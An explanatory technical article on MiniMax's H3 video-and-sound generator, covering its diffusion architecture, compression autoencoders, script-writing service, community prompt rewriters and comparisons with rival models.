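# MiniMax H3: how it generates and edits video, and how it compares with rival models

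## What H3 is and how AI video models work

MiniMax H3 is an AI model that generates and edits videos. The Shanghai company MiniMax released it on July 31, 2026. A user types a request and gets back a clip of 4 to 15 seconds with a stereo soundtrack. They can also add images, video clips or audio recordings to guide the result. H3 can also change existing footage, or copy the movements in one video onto the subject of another. MiniMax aims it at commercial work such as advertising, e-commerce, product design and games.

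MiniMax was founded in 2022 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters counts it among China's "AI tigers", a group of well-funded start-ups that compete with the country's technology giants and with American developers. On August 3, three days after H3's launch, MiniMax published the weights of the model's central component, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西, *又一国产模型重磅开源*, 2026). Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, within the limits of MiniMax's licence. Many prominent video models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service or a reseller.

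H3 is the third generation of MiniMax's video model series. According to its launch post, MiniMax built the video system from the ground up with Hailuo 01, then improved its efficiency, data quality and scale with Hailuo 02. H3 is separate from MiniMax M3, the company's language model, which accepts text, images and video but returns only text, according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* page.

The specifications below come from MiniMax's model card, the technical summary that accompanies the download.

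| Property | H3 |
|---|---|
| Length | 4–15 seconds |
| Frame rate | 24 frames per second |
| Picture size | 768p by default; 2K with an extra step |
| Aspect ratios | 21:9, 16:9, 4:3, 1:1, 3:4, 9:16 and others |
| Sound | stereo, 32 kHz |
| Dialogue languages with stable support | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish |

At 768p, the shorter side of the picture is 768 pixels, and 2K is the larger size. Audio at 32 kHz has 32,000 samples per second in each channel, compared with 44,100 on a CD. Other languages also work, but MiniMax promises less for them.

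MiniMax's developer documentation from late November 2026 lists three further variants of H3, called H3 Highspeed, H3 Lite and H3 Max, none of which goes above 768p. MiniMax has also released an image generator built on H3. As of mid-November, its *New Releases* page did not show the full technical report that MiniMax promised "soon" in its launch post. Most of what outsiders know about how H3 works therefore comes from MiniMax's own launch post, model card and published files.

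### From random noise to a finished clip

H3 is a diffusion model. In *Perspectives on diffusion*, the Google DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman (2023) traces the idea to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, who first proposed gradually destroying the structure in data and building a generator by learning to reverse the damage. In training, the developers take a real video, mix in random noise (like the static on an untuned television) and have a neural network estimate the clean version. They repeat this over a huge number of clips and at every noise level, from a light grain to pure static. The network is also given the noise level, because the task differs a good deal between those extremes, and a written description of the clip, so that words can guide what it generates.

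Generation runs the other way, starting from pure static. The network estimates the direction of a clean video, and the program moves a small distance that way, then repeats the process from the new position. A single large jump works badly because pure static is compatible with countless different videos, and the best single estimate is a blurry average of them. After a few steps the rough layout is settled, and the network can then work out edges, followed by textures. vLLM is a program for running large models, and the deployment guide in its *MiniMax H3* uses 50 steps for a standard H3 request.

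Standard diffusion models for video work on the entire clip at once instead of frame by frame. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* says that the results are often photorealistic, but the process is slow and doesn't allow changes while it runs. With H3, too, the user has to set the clip's length before generation begins.

The amount of data is a problem. A 15-second clip in H3's widescreen 768p format has 360 frames of 1344 by 768 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That comes to about 1.1 billion numbers, and the network would have to process all of them at each of the 50 steps. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) explains that most current generators of images, sound and video avoid this by working on a compressed version of the data.

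An autoencoder does this compression with two networks. The encoder turns the video into a much smaller set of numbers, called latents, and the decoder reconstructs the video from them. The two networks are trained together to make the copy as faithful as possible. Ordinary video files are also compressed, but Dieleman said in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that their formats save space in ways that can scramble the structure a generator needs to learn. An autoencoder for a generator has to produce latents that are both compact and easy to model.

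Developers train the autoencoder before the diffusion model, which works only on latents. When a user makes a request, the diffusion model turns random latents into clean ones, and the decoder then converts those into video. H3 has one autoencoder for the picture and another for sound. Going by MiniMax's compression factors, its picture latents hold less than a hundredth as many numbers as the raw pixels. This compression reduces quality because the decoder has to fill in whatever the encoder discarded, and very fine detail is lost first.

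The last component is the network that removes the noise. In H3 this is a Transformer, the same type of network that underlies ChatGPT and Gemini. A Transformer works on a sequence of units called tokens, which in a chatbot are pieces of words. In a video model, each token is a small patch of the compressed picture, covering a little square of the frame over a fraction of a second. The Transformer's main operation, attention, recomputes each token as a mixture of information from the others, weighted by relevance. A patch showing a woman's sleeve early in a clip can therefore draw on patches of the same sleeve later on, which helps keep her coat the same throughout. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the comparisons, and the computation needed rises steeply for longer clips and larger pictures.

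OpenAI's Sora made this combination famous in early 2024. Its Transformer received noisy tokens together with a prompt and produced the tokens without the noise, as *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes. H3 works the same way, but its sequence includes more kinds of material: the text, any images, clips or recordings the user supplied, and the new video and its soundtrack. The Transformer removes the noise from the new video and soundtrack together.

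### The three modules of H3

The Transformer and its autoencoders are only the middle of the system. A request to MiniMax's own service for a 2K video passes through three modules:

1. H3-Context-IR takes the user's text and files and works out how they relate to each other and to the video the user wants. It outputs a structured script in words, and may fill in details that the user left open.
2. H3-Base takes that script, along with any reference files, and generates the video and its sound at 768p.
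3. H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p video back into the H3 model together with the original script and files, and the model generates the clip afresh at 2K.

Only H3-Base is available for download. H3-Context-IR depends on several other models that MiniMax hosts, so the company offers it as a paid online service and publishes a guide for people who prefer to write the scripts themselves. MiniMax says it will release H3-Regenerate-2K when it is ready. MiniMax calls the script-writing step "critical to the quality of the final output", so a reviewer who downloads H3-Base and types in one casual sentence is testing a weaker system than the one customers use online.

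H3-Base comes in two versions. FL2VA works from text alone or from text plus a fixed first frame, last frame or both. Ref2VA works from references, which are images, clips or recordings that guide the result but don't have to appear in it unchanged. A reference might provide a face to keep or a camera movement to imitate.

### One model instead of many specialists

Developers have mostly built generative tools one task at a time. In its launch post, MiniMax describes video models that made clips only from text, from a still picture, or from a fixed opening and closing frame. Others copied a subject, a movement or a voice, or edited existing footage. Image generation had its own specialised models, and speech, sound effects and music were largely separate fields. This separation is a problem when a request combines several tasks. One of MiniMax's examples asks for the character in a picture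 to sing with the voice from a recording and the Hitchcock-style camera movement from a video clip. With specialised tools, that would take a subject model, a voice model and a motion model, and there is no obvious way to make all three work on the same shot.

MiniMax's central decision was to train a single model on all of these tasks together, from the earliest stage. Some of the training data is conventional and pairs text with images, with multi-shot videos and their stereo sound, or with audio in which speech, effects and music stay mixed. The rest is what the company calls generalized reference and editing data, in which each example has an input (an image, a recording, a video with sound), a target, and a text that explains how the two are related.

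Suppose one training example pairs a portrait with a film shot of the same woman, and its text describes her as the woman in the picture, now walking away from the camera. Another pairs two versions of a street scene, and its text says the second shows the same scene as the first, but at night. A traditional developer would treat the portrait example as subject reference and the street example as editing, and train a separate model for each. For H3 they are the same task, because in each case the model gets some material and a description of a relationship and has to produce the target. A user should then be able to describe a relationship that no developer has defined as a task, and have a fair chance of getting the intended result.

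The approach depends on the quality of the descriptions. An ordinary caption only has to describe the target video, but these must also describe how it relates to the input, how the inputs relate to each other, and how sound and picture fit together across several shots. MiniMax built dedicated models to write them. Most items require around 100,000 tokens of analysis, which the pipeline then condenses to about 4,000 on average.

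Building one model for every task also created engineering problems. MiniMax gave up the architecture of Hailuo 02, which had worked well, because it would have complicated such a model. The mixture of inputs also tripled the variance in the length of the training sequences, and uneven lengths make it hard to keep all the chips in use. MiniMax separated reading the inputs from generating the output and tuned each for the hardware, and it reports that this raised training throughput by nearly 30%.

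It is hard to tell from outside how much the unified training improved the videos. The launch post includes no experiment comparing a unified model with specialist models trained on the same data with the same computing power. MiniMax writes that the right mixing ratio of tasks "is key", but does not give the ratio. The finished product is also less unified than the training approach, because the two versions of H3-Base are task-specific and MiniMax's online service rejects any request that combines a fixed first or last frame with reference material. Both versions may well have gained from the shared training, but users still have to choose between them.

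In *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find that H3 does not always make good use of the inputs it accepts. They write that it accepts a wider range of inputs than Sora, LTX-Video or Alibaba's Wan series, which work mainly from text and images. But on tasks where the prompt deliberately left out something that the other inputs supplied, H3 failed more often than it succeeded.

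### The rival models

H3 entered a crowded market, and Baptista described ByteDance and Kuaishou as its leaders at the time. These are the models that H3 most often has to compete with:

- Seedance comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Version 2.0 drew wide attention earlier in 2026 for sophisticated clips made from combinations of text, images, audio and video, much the same offer as H3's. The reseller EvoLink (2026) now advertises version 2.5.
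- Kling is the video model of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Version 3.0 came out shortly before Seedance 2.0.
- Wan and HappyHorse both belong to Alibaba. The versions competing with H3 in early August 2026 were Wan 2.7 and HappyHorse-1.0.
- Gemini Omni is Google's multimodal competitor. Its Flash version was among the models that H3 beat to first place on a public leaderboard for video editing in August, according to Zhidongxi.
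- Veo is Google's dedicated line of video generators.
- Grok Imagine is the image and video generator of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

A comparison applies only to the model versions tested. A test from H3's launch week that includes Seedance 2.0 doesn't show how H3 compares with Seedance 2.5.

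## How H3 turns a request into a detailed script

H3-Context-IR turns a user's request, usually a sentence or two, into the kind of detailed script that H3 works best from. It resembles a shooting script, with numbered shots, timed cuts, camera movements and separate notes on the sound. IR stands for intermediate representation, meaning the script, which sits between the request and the generator.

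### From request to script

Every request to the service needs a written instruction of up to 7,000 characters and a video length in whole seconds. *Create H3-Context-IR Task*, a page in MiniMax's developer documentation, also lists the roles a user can give to an attached file: first frame, last frame, reference image, reference video or reference audio. A photo used as a first frame becomes the opening picture of the video, while the same photo used as a reference image may contribute only a face. The service returns text without starting a video, so a developer can read and edit the script before passing it to H3-Base.

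MiniMax lists four kinds of work that happen between the request and the script: parsing the instruction, linking material across text, images and sound, working out the timing, and logical reasoning. The company hasn't said which models do this work or how they divide it, so the best evidence of what the service does is its output. The model card includes several finished scripts without the requests behind them, and the developer documentation contains requests that clearly match them.

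One of these requests comes with a photo of a bowl of ramen and a family at the table behind it. In 16 words, the user asks for the focus to move to the people and for more steam from the bowl. The script for the eight-second clip has more than 600 words. Its first line makes the photo the frame at 0.00 seconds. The script then describes the photo at length, including the two slices of pork and the colour of each person's shirt. After that, it sets out the changes in order, with the steam thickening early on, the focus shifting in the middle seconds, and the family then starting to move.

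H3 added much of the rest without being asked, including a fixed camera, a woman picking up pickles with her chopsticks, and a guitar and a koto (a Japanese zither) in the background. The family's mouths move in silent conversation, presumably because the user supplied no lines. The only limit MiniMax states on such additions is that they must keep to the user's original intent.

### The starship bridge

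The model card's text-only example is a ten-second clip set on the bridge of a starship. The matching request has 32 words. It describes an epic teaser in which a female captain stands alone at a huge window while the last fleet gathers and jumps away, shaking the bridge and leaving her behind. H3-Context-IR turned this into about 370 words under three headings:

| Field | What belongs in it | In the starship script |
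|---|---|---|
| `integrated_multimodal_description` | The shots in order, with action, camera, speech and sounds tied to an action | Shot 1: the captain from behind, with the fleet outside and the camera moving in slowly. Shot 2, from 4.5 seconds: a close-up of her face as the flash comes and the camera shakes |
| `overall_soundscape` | Background and physical sounds over the whole clip | The hum of the ship, a rising whine, a deep boom with rattling metal, then the hum again |
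| `non_diegetic_music` | Music that only the audience hears | A slow orchestral score with a French horn, which swells and stops dead after the jump |

The first shot needs no timestamp because it starts at zero. Each later shot gets a number and a cut time. In the second shot, the script refers to the woman as "the captain from Shot 1", which links the face in the close-up to the figure with her back to the camera. The request describes her only as a female captain, and the script adds that she is in her late forties, with an athletic build, silver-streaked black hair and a navy tunic.

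The model card reports 5,650 input tokens and 2,915 output tokens for this script. The request is perhaps 40 tokens, so nearly all of the input must be instructions that MiniMax adds. The finished script would take around 500 tokens, and the rest of the output is probably intermediate work that the user never sees. Attachments raise both counts, and the ramen script took 12,800 tokens in and 10,022 out.

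In the developer documentation, MiniMax ran the starship request for a five-second clip. The cut now comes at 2.8 seconds. The story is the same as in the longer script, but the captain is slender with silver hair, the ships' thrusters glow orange instead of blue, and the music ends with a cello instead of a horn. Anything the user leaves open can change from one request to the next. Someone who needs the same captain in five clips has to describe her, supply a picture of her, or copy her description from the first script. Going by its timestamps, this run took 29 seconds, and generation can't begin until the script is ready.

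### Scripts for reference files

When the user supplies reference material, the script has six sections instead of three. The first defines each subject, gives it a numbered label and ties it to a file. The second summarizes the task, and the third, a "retention analysis", records how much of each reference the new video should keep. The fourth describes the shots in detail using the same labels, and the last two cover the soundscape and music. Scripts for editing existing footage also use these six sections.

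The format is repetitive. MiniMax's example defines a coffee shop by its brick wall, orange sofa and neon sign, lists these features again under retention, and describes them once more in the first shot. When a user asked why in the forum thread *Some question about VIDEO_PROMPT_WRITING_GUIDE_ref_en.md*, a reply explained that the first passage defines the reference, the second states what happens to it, and the third describes how it looks in each shot. The reply also explained that "partially preserved" means some feature of the reference changes or drops out, so a coffee shop still counts as fully preserved if one shot shows only its table. Users don't have to copy the template exactly, but each label has to keep one meaning throughout.

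Writing such a script by hand takes a lot of work, and someone has to look at and listen to the files first. In a model card example with one video and one voice recording, the service used 33,323 input tokens to produce the script for a five-second clip.

### Why H3 responds to scripts

The scripts resemble the long descriptions that accompanied H3's training examples. MiniMax calls this way of describing training examples Contextual Omni Representation, and considers it the basis of H3's ability to follow a broad range of instructions.

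H3-Context-IR does the corresponding job when a customer sends a request. In training, a captioning model could describe a target video that already existed, but a new request has no target video yet, so the service has to generate the details itself, including the captain's hair.

The scripts probably don't match the training descriptions exactly. All the scripts on the model card are far shorter than the average training description, which is 4,000 tokens long. MiniMax hasn't published any of the training descriptions, so outsiders can only guess how closely the scripts follow them.

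### Does the detail help, or the format?

A script contains far more content than a casual request and arranges it under headings that H3 recognizes. In *VideoGen Model 1*, Grossman and Koenig (2026) tried to separate the effect of the headings from that of the added content. They are the technology chief and chief executive of VideoGen, and they ran the test on the company's own version of H3, which it had trained further.

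They wrote 30 prompts on subjects from advertising to nature, and rendered three versions of each:

- The raw version was the prompt as written, 15 words long on average.
- For the format-only version, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) sorted the same content into H3's three fields without adding visual detail. The average rose to 27 words.
- The expanded version used the same fields, but the model also invented a setting, action, camera work and sound, for an average of 237 words.

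One raw prompt was a request for an ad for a soy candle brand called Ember & Oak. In the expanded version, the candle stands on a cream linen runner in an amber glass jar with the brand name on its label, and the camera cuts to the flame at 2.8 seconds. The random starting noise and all other settings stayed the same across the three versions. Two AI judges, VA-Judger and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each of the 90 clips from 1 to 10 on five qualities. They received the original prompt but not the rewrite.

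| Change in average overall score (95% interval) | VA-Judger | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only over raw | +0.07 (−0.51 to +0.62) | +0.32 (+0.09 to +0.56) |
| Expanded over format-only | +0.63 (+0.11 to +1.15) | +0.15 (−0.03 to +0.35) |
| Expanded over raw | +0.70 (+0.22 to +1.18) | +0.47 (+0.21 to +0.74) |

Both judges scored the expanded prompts above the raw ones. Nearly all of the gain in VA-Judger's scores comes from the added detail, while about two thirds of the gain in Gemini's comes from the format. With 30 prompts, the intervals are too wide to establish how much each contributes. The format-only version also wasn't a pure test of format, because it included a request for natural sound wherever the user hadn't mentioned sound.

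The extra detail most clearly improved how well the clip matched the original prompt. Compared with formatting alone, it raised that score by 0.97 points with VA-Judger and 0.50 with Gemini. Details that nobody asked for may improve the match because a vague request leaves the generator to settle everything at once, whereas a detailed script specifies, for example, that the brand name appears on the jar.

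Picture quality scores barely changed with either judge. VA-Judger's audio quality score rose by a full point, but 22 of the expanded prompts included background music, compared with only one of the format-only prompts, so the music may explain the increase. The study was also limited to clips of about five seconds at 832 by 480 pixels. VideoGen used its own rewriter, so the study is evidence about prompt expansion in general rather than H3-Context-IR, which could do better or worse.

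For editing, *Decoupled Adaptation, Joint Alteration* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tests several ways of writing H3 prompts that change a clip's picture and sound together. Scripts from MiniMax's service gave slightly better image quality, but did worse on the other measures than the researchers' own planner, which works out how the parts of a scene depend on each other before it writes anything. When a model wrote the script in a single stage, without seeing or hearing the source clip, the script was correctly formatted but didn't match the actual scene well.

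### Running H3 without the service

A user who downloads H3-Base and prompts it directly gets none of this help. In the forum thread *Very bad prompt adherence*, one such user complained that H3 ignored prompts completely and made nearly everything look like a television advert. The user had asked for a person who looks at a flower and then at a cat, and got something else. Another user replied that H3 followed prompts better than any other open model they had tried, if the prompt was in the proper form. The first user then admitted they had not used H3-Context-IR.

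The simplest fix is to call MiniMax's service for the script and generate the video locally. MiniMax permits this for both testing and commercial production. It still hadn't released the service's code in late November 2026. But using the service means the request and its files leave the user's machine and pass through MiniMax's moderation.

#### MiniMax's prompt guides

MiniMax also publishes two guides that standardise much of the wording, one for text and fixed frames and one for references. A camera movement, for instance, has a type, an amplitude and a speed, as in "pushes in with small amplitude at slow speed". Each speaker keeps the same number throughout, and every spoken line sits between tags along with the name of its language.

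Users don't have to write this script by hand. MiniMax's *H3 Prompt Writing* (2026) packages the guides as a "skill", a set of instructions that a general-purpose language model can load. The model identifies the type of request, opens the matching guide and writes the script. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Official Skills* (2026), this requires no connection to MiniMax. VideoGen's rewriter, which works from H3's prompt guide, cost about two cents per prompt. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) also used a language model to add plausible sounds to 100,000 prompts and put them into H3's format, in order to train a faster version of H3.

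The guides have small faults. In *Possibly a small mistake in docs/VIDEO_PROMPT_WRITING_GUIDE_base_en.md*, forum user hum-ma points out an example that labels a woman as speaker 1 and two children who shout together as speakers 1 and 2. More seriously, even a careful reader can get the wrong result. In *Update documentation to Please add how to character swap*, a user wanted the woman from one picture to replace the people in two others. She appeared in the first shot, but the next two showed the original people. The user's script left out some of the six sections and wrote the times differently, so the script may be at fault rather than H3.

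#### Community rewriters

Independent developers have built local substitutes for H3-Context-IR. Lightx2v released one within days of the weights' release. It is a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, for the language model Qwen3.6-27B, and ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Prompt Rewriter LoRA* (2026) describes it as a learned approximation of the official service. It handles only text and needs roughly 13 to 28 GB of graphics memory, depending on how far the user compresses it. A smaller version, covered in ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Prompt Rewriter LoRA 8B* (2026), also reads first and last frames, but not references. geocine's rewriter, described in *MiniMax H3 Prompt Enhancer, powered by a fine-tuned 350M-parameter model*, is much smaller, at about 700 MB.

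Another add-on, *H3 IR Qwen3.6 27B LoRA*, does cover references. Its developers trained it to imitate H3-Context-IR and tested it on 100 requests held out from training. Ninety-five of the scripts had a valid format and mentioned every file. Their average similarity to the official scripts was 0.48. This score is hard to interpret because two good scripts for the same request can differ as much as the two starship captains do.

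*OpenH3-IR*, by contrast, works with almost any language model that can view images. It checks the script against more than a hundred rules, some of which concern timing. H3 can only make clips with certain numbers of frames, so a request for ten seconds yields 243 frames, or 10.125 seconds, and the program checks each cut against that length. Dialogue written by the user bypasses the language model, so the model can't paraphrase it.

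The tool's developer shows one comparison between videos made from the raw request and from the full script, using the same starting noise and reference picture. The request was for a woman to walk out onto a gantry in the rain and stop when she sees the city below. With the raw request, she walks towards the camera, then away from it, and never arrives. With the full script, she walks out, and at five seconds the video cuts to a close-up of her looking down at the city. The developer chose this example, but reports seeing the same pattern repeatedly.

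H3-Context-IR can analyse recordings, but the add-on trained to imitate it needs another program to turn the audio into text first. OpenH3-IR can't process audio either, so the user has to type in a description of the recording. Its developer warns that a language model asked about a piece of music will produce a made-up answer that sounds confident. H3-Base still receives the recording itself, so it can copy a voice even when the script describes that voice badly.

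## How H3 generates picture and stereo sound together

H3-Base, the downloadable generator, uses one network to produce the picture and the soundtrack in a single process. vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3* describes the sound as "not dubbed on afterwards". Suppose a script describes a 15-second widescreen clip in which a woman knocks on a door, waits, and says "It's only me." H3 generates her hand and the sound of the knock over the same series of steps, so each can still change to fit the other. With specialist models, one would generate silent footage, a second would add the knock, and a third would add the voice and try to match it to lip movements that were already fixed.

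H3-Base generates a clip in four stages. It encodes the script, packs the result into one sequence with random latents for picture and sound, removes the noise from those latents, and decodes them. Removing the noise takes most of the time. When vLLM (2026) timed the generation of a ten-second clip on eight NVIDIA B300 chips, the Transformer, which does this step, took 51.8 of the 56.9 seconds, and decoding took about one second.

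### Encoding the script

H3's text encoder is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters that reads text and images. MiniMax uses its full pretrained weights but doesn't use it to generate text. A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, then revises the list layer by layer until it can predict the next word. H3 takes these lists, called hidden states, from the 50th layer and passes them to its own Transformer. By that layer, the list for "knocks" also reflects who is knocking and on what. MiniMax hasn't explained why it chose the 50th layer. A plausible reason is that the final layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word, which H3 doesn't need to do.

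MiniMax also added special tokens to the encoder's vocabulary, including the tag that opens a spoken line. H3 therefore needs the configuration files from MiniMax's download, not Alibaba's originals.

The text encoder can't process sound, so a user's recording goes only to the audio autoencoder. A picture goes to both the text encoder and the visual autoencoder.

### Compressing the picture

A text-only request includes no footage to compress, so the picture starts as random latents. The design of the autoencoder, H3-VisualVAE, still determines how many latents the clip needs.

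H3-VisualVAE compresses video by a factor of 16 in height, 16 in width and 4 in time, and stores 24 numbers at each position that remains. A block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames has 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and these become 24 numbers, a reduction by a factor of 128. The Transformer then takes the positions in squares of two by two. One visual token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames and arrives as 96 numbers. For a 15-second clip at 1344 by 768, the sum is:

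| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens across the frame | 1344 ÷ 32 | 42 |
| Tokens down the frame | 768 ÷ 32 | 24 |
| Steps in time | 15 × 24 ÷ 4 | 90 |
| Visual tokens in the clip | 42 × 24 × 90 | 90,720 |

In its guide to running H3 locally, MiniMax (2026) tells users to pick picture sizes in multiples of 32, which fit this grid evenly. Without the two-by-two grouping, the clip would have about 363,000 tokens, and attention would require 16 times as many comparisons.

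The figure of 90,720 is nominal. H3 rounds a 15-second request up to 362 frames, and LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) gives dimensions for a five-second clip that imply about 37,800 tokens, including text and sound. The same division gives 30,240, so the implied count is a quarter higher. The frame counts in published tests (124, 243, 345 and 362) all differ by multiples of 17, so the autoencoder may work in blocks of 17 frames and use an extra time step for the start of each block. If so, a 15-second clip would have nearly 108,000 visual tokens. But vLLM reports 58,758 tokens for its ten-second test, fewer than either method gives, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

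Such heavy compression loses some detail. In *KVAE-3.0*, Kirillov, Parkhomenko and colleagues (2026) measured the loss by passing 720p test videos through three autoencoders and comparing the outputs with the originals. They work at Kandinsky Lab, a rival developer, and one of the autoencoders is their own.

| Autoencoder | Numbers per 32 × 32 × 4 block | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
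|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.3-Action | 96 | 32.79 dB | 0.878 | 0.181 |
| MiniMax H3 | 96 | 32.44 dB | 0.877 | 0.176 |
| KVAE-3D-3.0 | 128 | 31.72 dB | 0.866 | 0.175 |

PSNR measures the error in individual pixels, and 32.44 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4% of the full brightness range. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. On all three measures, H3's autoencoder is about as good as the best in the group.

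MiniMax also says it made the latents easier for the generator to model, but gives no figures. Kirillov and colleagues tested this by training comparable video generators on H3's latents and on those from their own system, KVAE. Human raters preferred the videos from the KVAE generator on every criterion, even though KVAE reconstructs video slightly less accurately by PSNR and SSIM. This is weak evidence because the lab was testing its own product against a competitor's, and KVAE also had a third more numbers per token, but it suggests that MiniMax has room to improve H3's latents.

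### Compressing the sound

A separate autoencoder, H3-AudioVAE, compresses each audio channel from 32,000 samples per second to 40 latents per second, so each latent covers 800 samples, or 25 milliseconds. The 15-second clip needs 600 latents per channel. Even if each latent takes its own token, the soundtrack makes up little more than 1% of the sequence.

H3 also divides sound more finely in time than picture. One visual token spans four frames, or a sixth of a second, and almost seven audio latents per channel fit into that interval. The knock on the door can therefore start at a precise moment in the audio, while the matching hand movement has to come from a visual token that covers four frames.

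H3-AudioVAE encodes the left and right channels separately with the same encoder and recombines them after decoding. The alternative is to encode both channels jointly. When Kirillov and colleagues switched their own audio autoencoder from mono to joint stereo without giving it more numbers per latent, its accuracy fell by 3.6 dB on sound effects and 5.3 dB on music. They had to change the training further to make joint stereo work. H3 avoids this problem, but it uses twice as many latents as joint encoding would, and its Transformer has to model how the two channels relate, for example when a car passes from left to right.

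MiniMax has published no measurements of H3-AudioVAE. A forum user, DDDPG, ran a dataset called SDD through the autoencoder, posted measurements in *Nice work, will the training recipe opensource soon?*, and asked MiniMax whether they looked about right.

| Measure | User's result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SI-SDR, the strength of the signal relative to the error | 10.00 dB (±0.35) |
| Distance between spectra (lower is better) | 1.016 (±0.019) |
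| Distance between mel spectra, which approximate human hearing | 0.535 (±0.009) |
| Phase coherence within each channel (1 is perfect) | 0.9585 (±0.0032) |
| Phase coherence between the channels (1 is perfect) | 0.9560 (±0.0032) |

An SI-SDR of 10 dB means the signal has ten times the power of the error. The last row is the most relevant to stereo, because small timing differences between the ears help people locate a sound. The value of 0.956 means the autoencoder preserves most of that timing information, even though it processes each channel separately.

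These numbers come from one person's private test, with no description of the settings. SDD is probably the Song Describer Dataset, a music collection, in which case the results are weak evidence about speech. SI-SDR in particular depends heavily on the material. The mono autoencoder of Kirillov and colleagues scored 11.3 dB on music, 9.1 on speech and only 1.2 on sound effects.

#### Speech, effects and music in one mix

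MiniMax trained H3 on recordings in which voices, sound effects and music overlap, so H3 also generates them together. This should help in a scene like the one at the door, where the voice and the knock should have the same echo because they are in the same room. But H3 returns a single stereo mix with no separate music track, so an editor who likes the voice but not the music can't simply mute the music.

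Users control the mix through the script, which has separate fields for the soundscape and the music. For example, LMSYS's test prompt about three cats with brass instruments sets the music field to "N/A" and adds that no human voice is heard.

### One sequence and one set of weights

With the script encoded and the random latents ready, H3-Base joins them into a single long sequence. An input layer expands each visual token from 96 numbers to 5,376, the width that the Transformer uses throughout. The sequence goes through 50 blocks, each of which has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, a smaller network that processes every token by itself. (vLLM counts 52 blocks, perhaps because it includes a short preparatory stage.)

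According to Diffusers' *Add MiniMax-H3*, the open-source library tags each row of this sequence as text, audio or video, then runs attention over all the rows without restrictions. When the model generates a patch of the woman's mouth, it can therefore use the words of her line, the sound of her voice and the picture of her mouth a second later. It can likewise use the picture when it generates the audio.

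MiniMax calls the design single-stream. The attention and feed-forward layers have no parts reserved for one type of material, so the same weights process a patch of door and a slice of the knock. Another common design gives each type its own weights and lets them exchange information at certain points. That allows more specialisation but is more complicated. MiniMax chose the simpler structure because it wanted a model that could scale and take on many tasks. The developer komixenon, in *Huge Thanks for Using a Single-Stream Transformer*, found it easy to split H3's work across several graphics cards because text, picture and sound didn't have to be packed and unpacked separately.

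#### Where picture and sound differ

Roughly 13 billion of H3-Omni-Transformer's 33 billion parameters are in its adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN) component, which contains most of what is specific to picture or sound.

Before a block processes a token, it rescales the token's numbers to a standard range. AdaLN then adjusts them:

adjusted token = scale × standardised token + shift

The scale and shift depend on the noise level and, in H3, on whether the token is text, audio or video. Another set of values controls how much of each layer's result goes back into the token. The shared layers can therefore process pictures and sound differently using the same weights.

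These adjustments don't depend on the user's request, so a program can calculate them once for each noise level and store the results. People who only want to generate videos can then leave the 13 billion parameters out of memory. MiniMax released them anyway for developers who want to train H3 further. The company reports that separate AdaLN settings for each type of material improve the output with little overhead, but it hasn't published the comparison.

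#### Position in space and time

Attention by itself ignores order. It would treat a shuffled clip exactly like the original, so each token needs a position. H3 represents that position with three coordinates, for time, height and width.

The method, rotary position embedding, treats the numbers in a token as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Attention compares two lists of numbers, usually called the query *q* and the key *k*. If *R* is the rotation, *q* sits at position *m* and *k* at position *n*, then

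(*R*ₘ*q*) · (*R*ₙ*k*) = *q* · (*R*ₙ₋ₘ*k*)

The positions appear on the right-hand side only as a difference, so the model can learn a rule such as "look at the same spot a moment earlier" once and apply it anywhere in the clip. According to LMSYS, H3 rotates 96 of the 128 numbers in each attention head and leaves the other 32 unchanged, so those carry no position information. MiniMax hasn't described how it assigns positions to sound, but picture and sound presumably share the time coordinate, which would give a voice a position close to that of the lips producing it.

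### Removing the noise

The standard setting of 50 steps means 50 noise levels, counting both pure static and the clean result. The Transformer runs 49 times, once for each move from one level to the next. On each run it estimates one direction for the picture latents and another for the audio latents, and the program moves each slightly in its estimated direction.

Many diffusion models need two runs per step. To make the output follow the prompt more closely, they make one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

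guided estimate = without prompt + strength × (with prompt − without prompt)

MiniMax trained the released version to produce the guided estimate directly. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* notes that H3 therefore doesn't need the second run, which roughly halves the computation.

Although picture and sound go through the Transformer together, they lose their noise at different rates. H3 starts from evenly spaced levels σ between 1 and 0 and shifts them with the formula

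shifted level = *s*σ ÷ (1 + (*s* − 1)σ)

vLLM's default settings use *s* = 12 for the picture and *s* = 3 for the sound. A larger *s* keeps the noise high for longer. Working through the formula for the standard 49 runs gives these levels:

| Runs completed | Noise left in the picture | Noise left in the sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 97% | 88% |
| 25 | 92% | 74% |
| 40 | 73% | 40% |
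| 48 | 20% | 6% |
| 49 | 0% | 0% |

The sound takes shape well before the picture. Halfway through, the voice and the knock already have a rough form, while the picture is still over nine-tenths noise. Developers often use a strong shift for video because neighbouring pixels are so similar that the layout shows through even heavy noise, and most of the important features are set near the start. MiniMax hasn't said how it chose the two values, or whether the earlier start for sound helps synchronisation.

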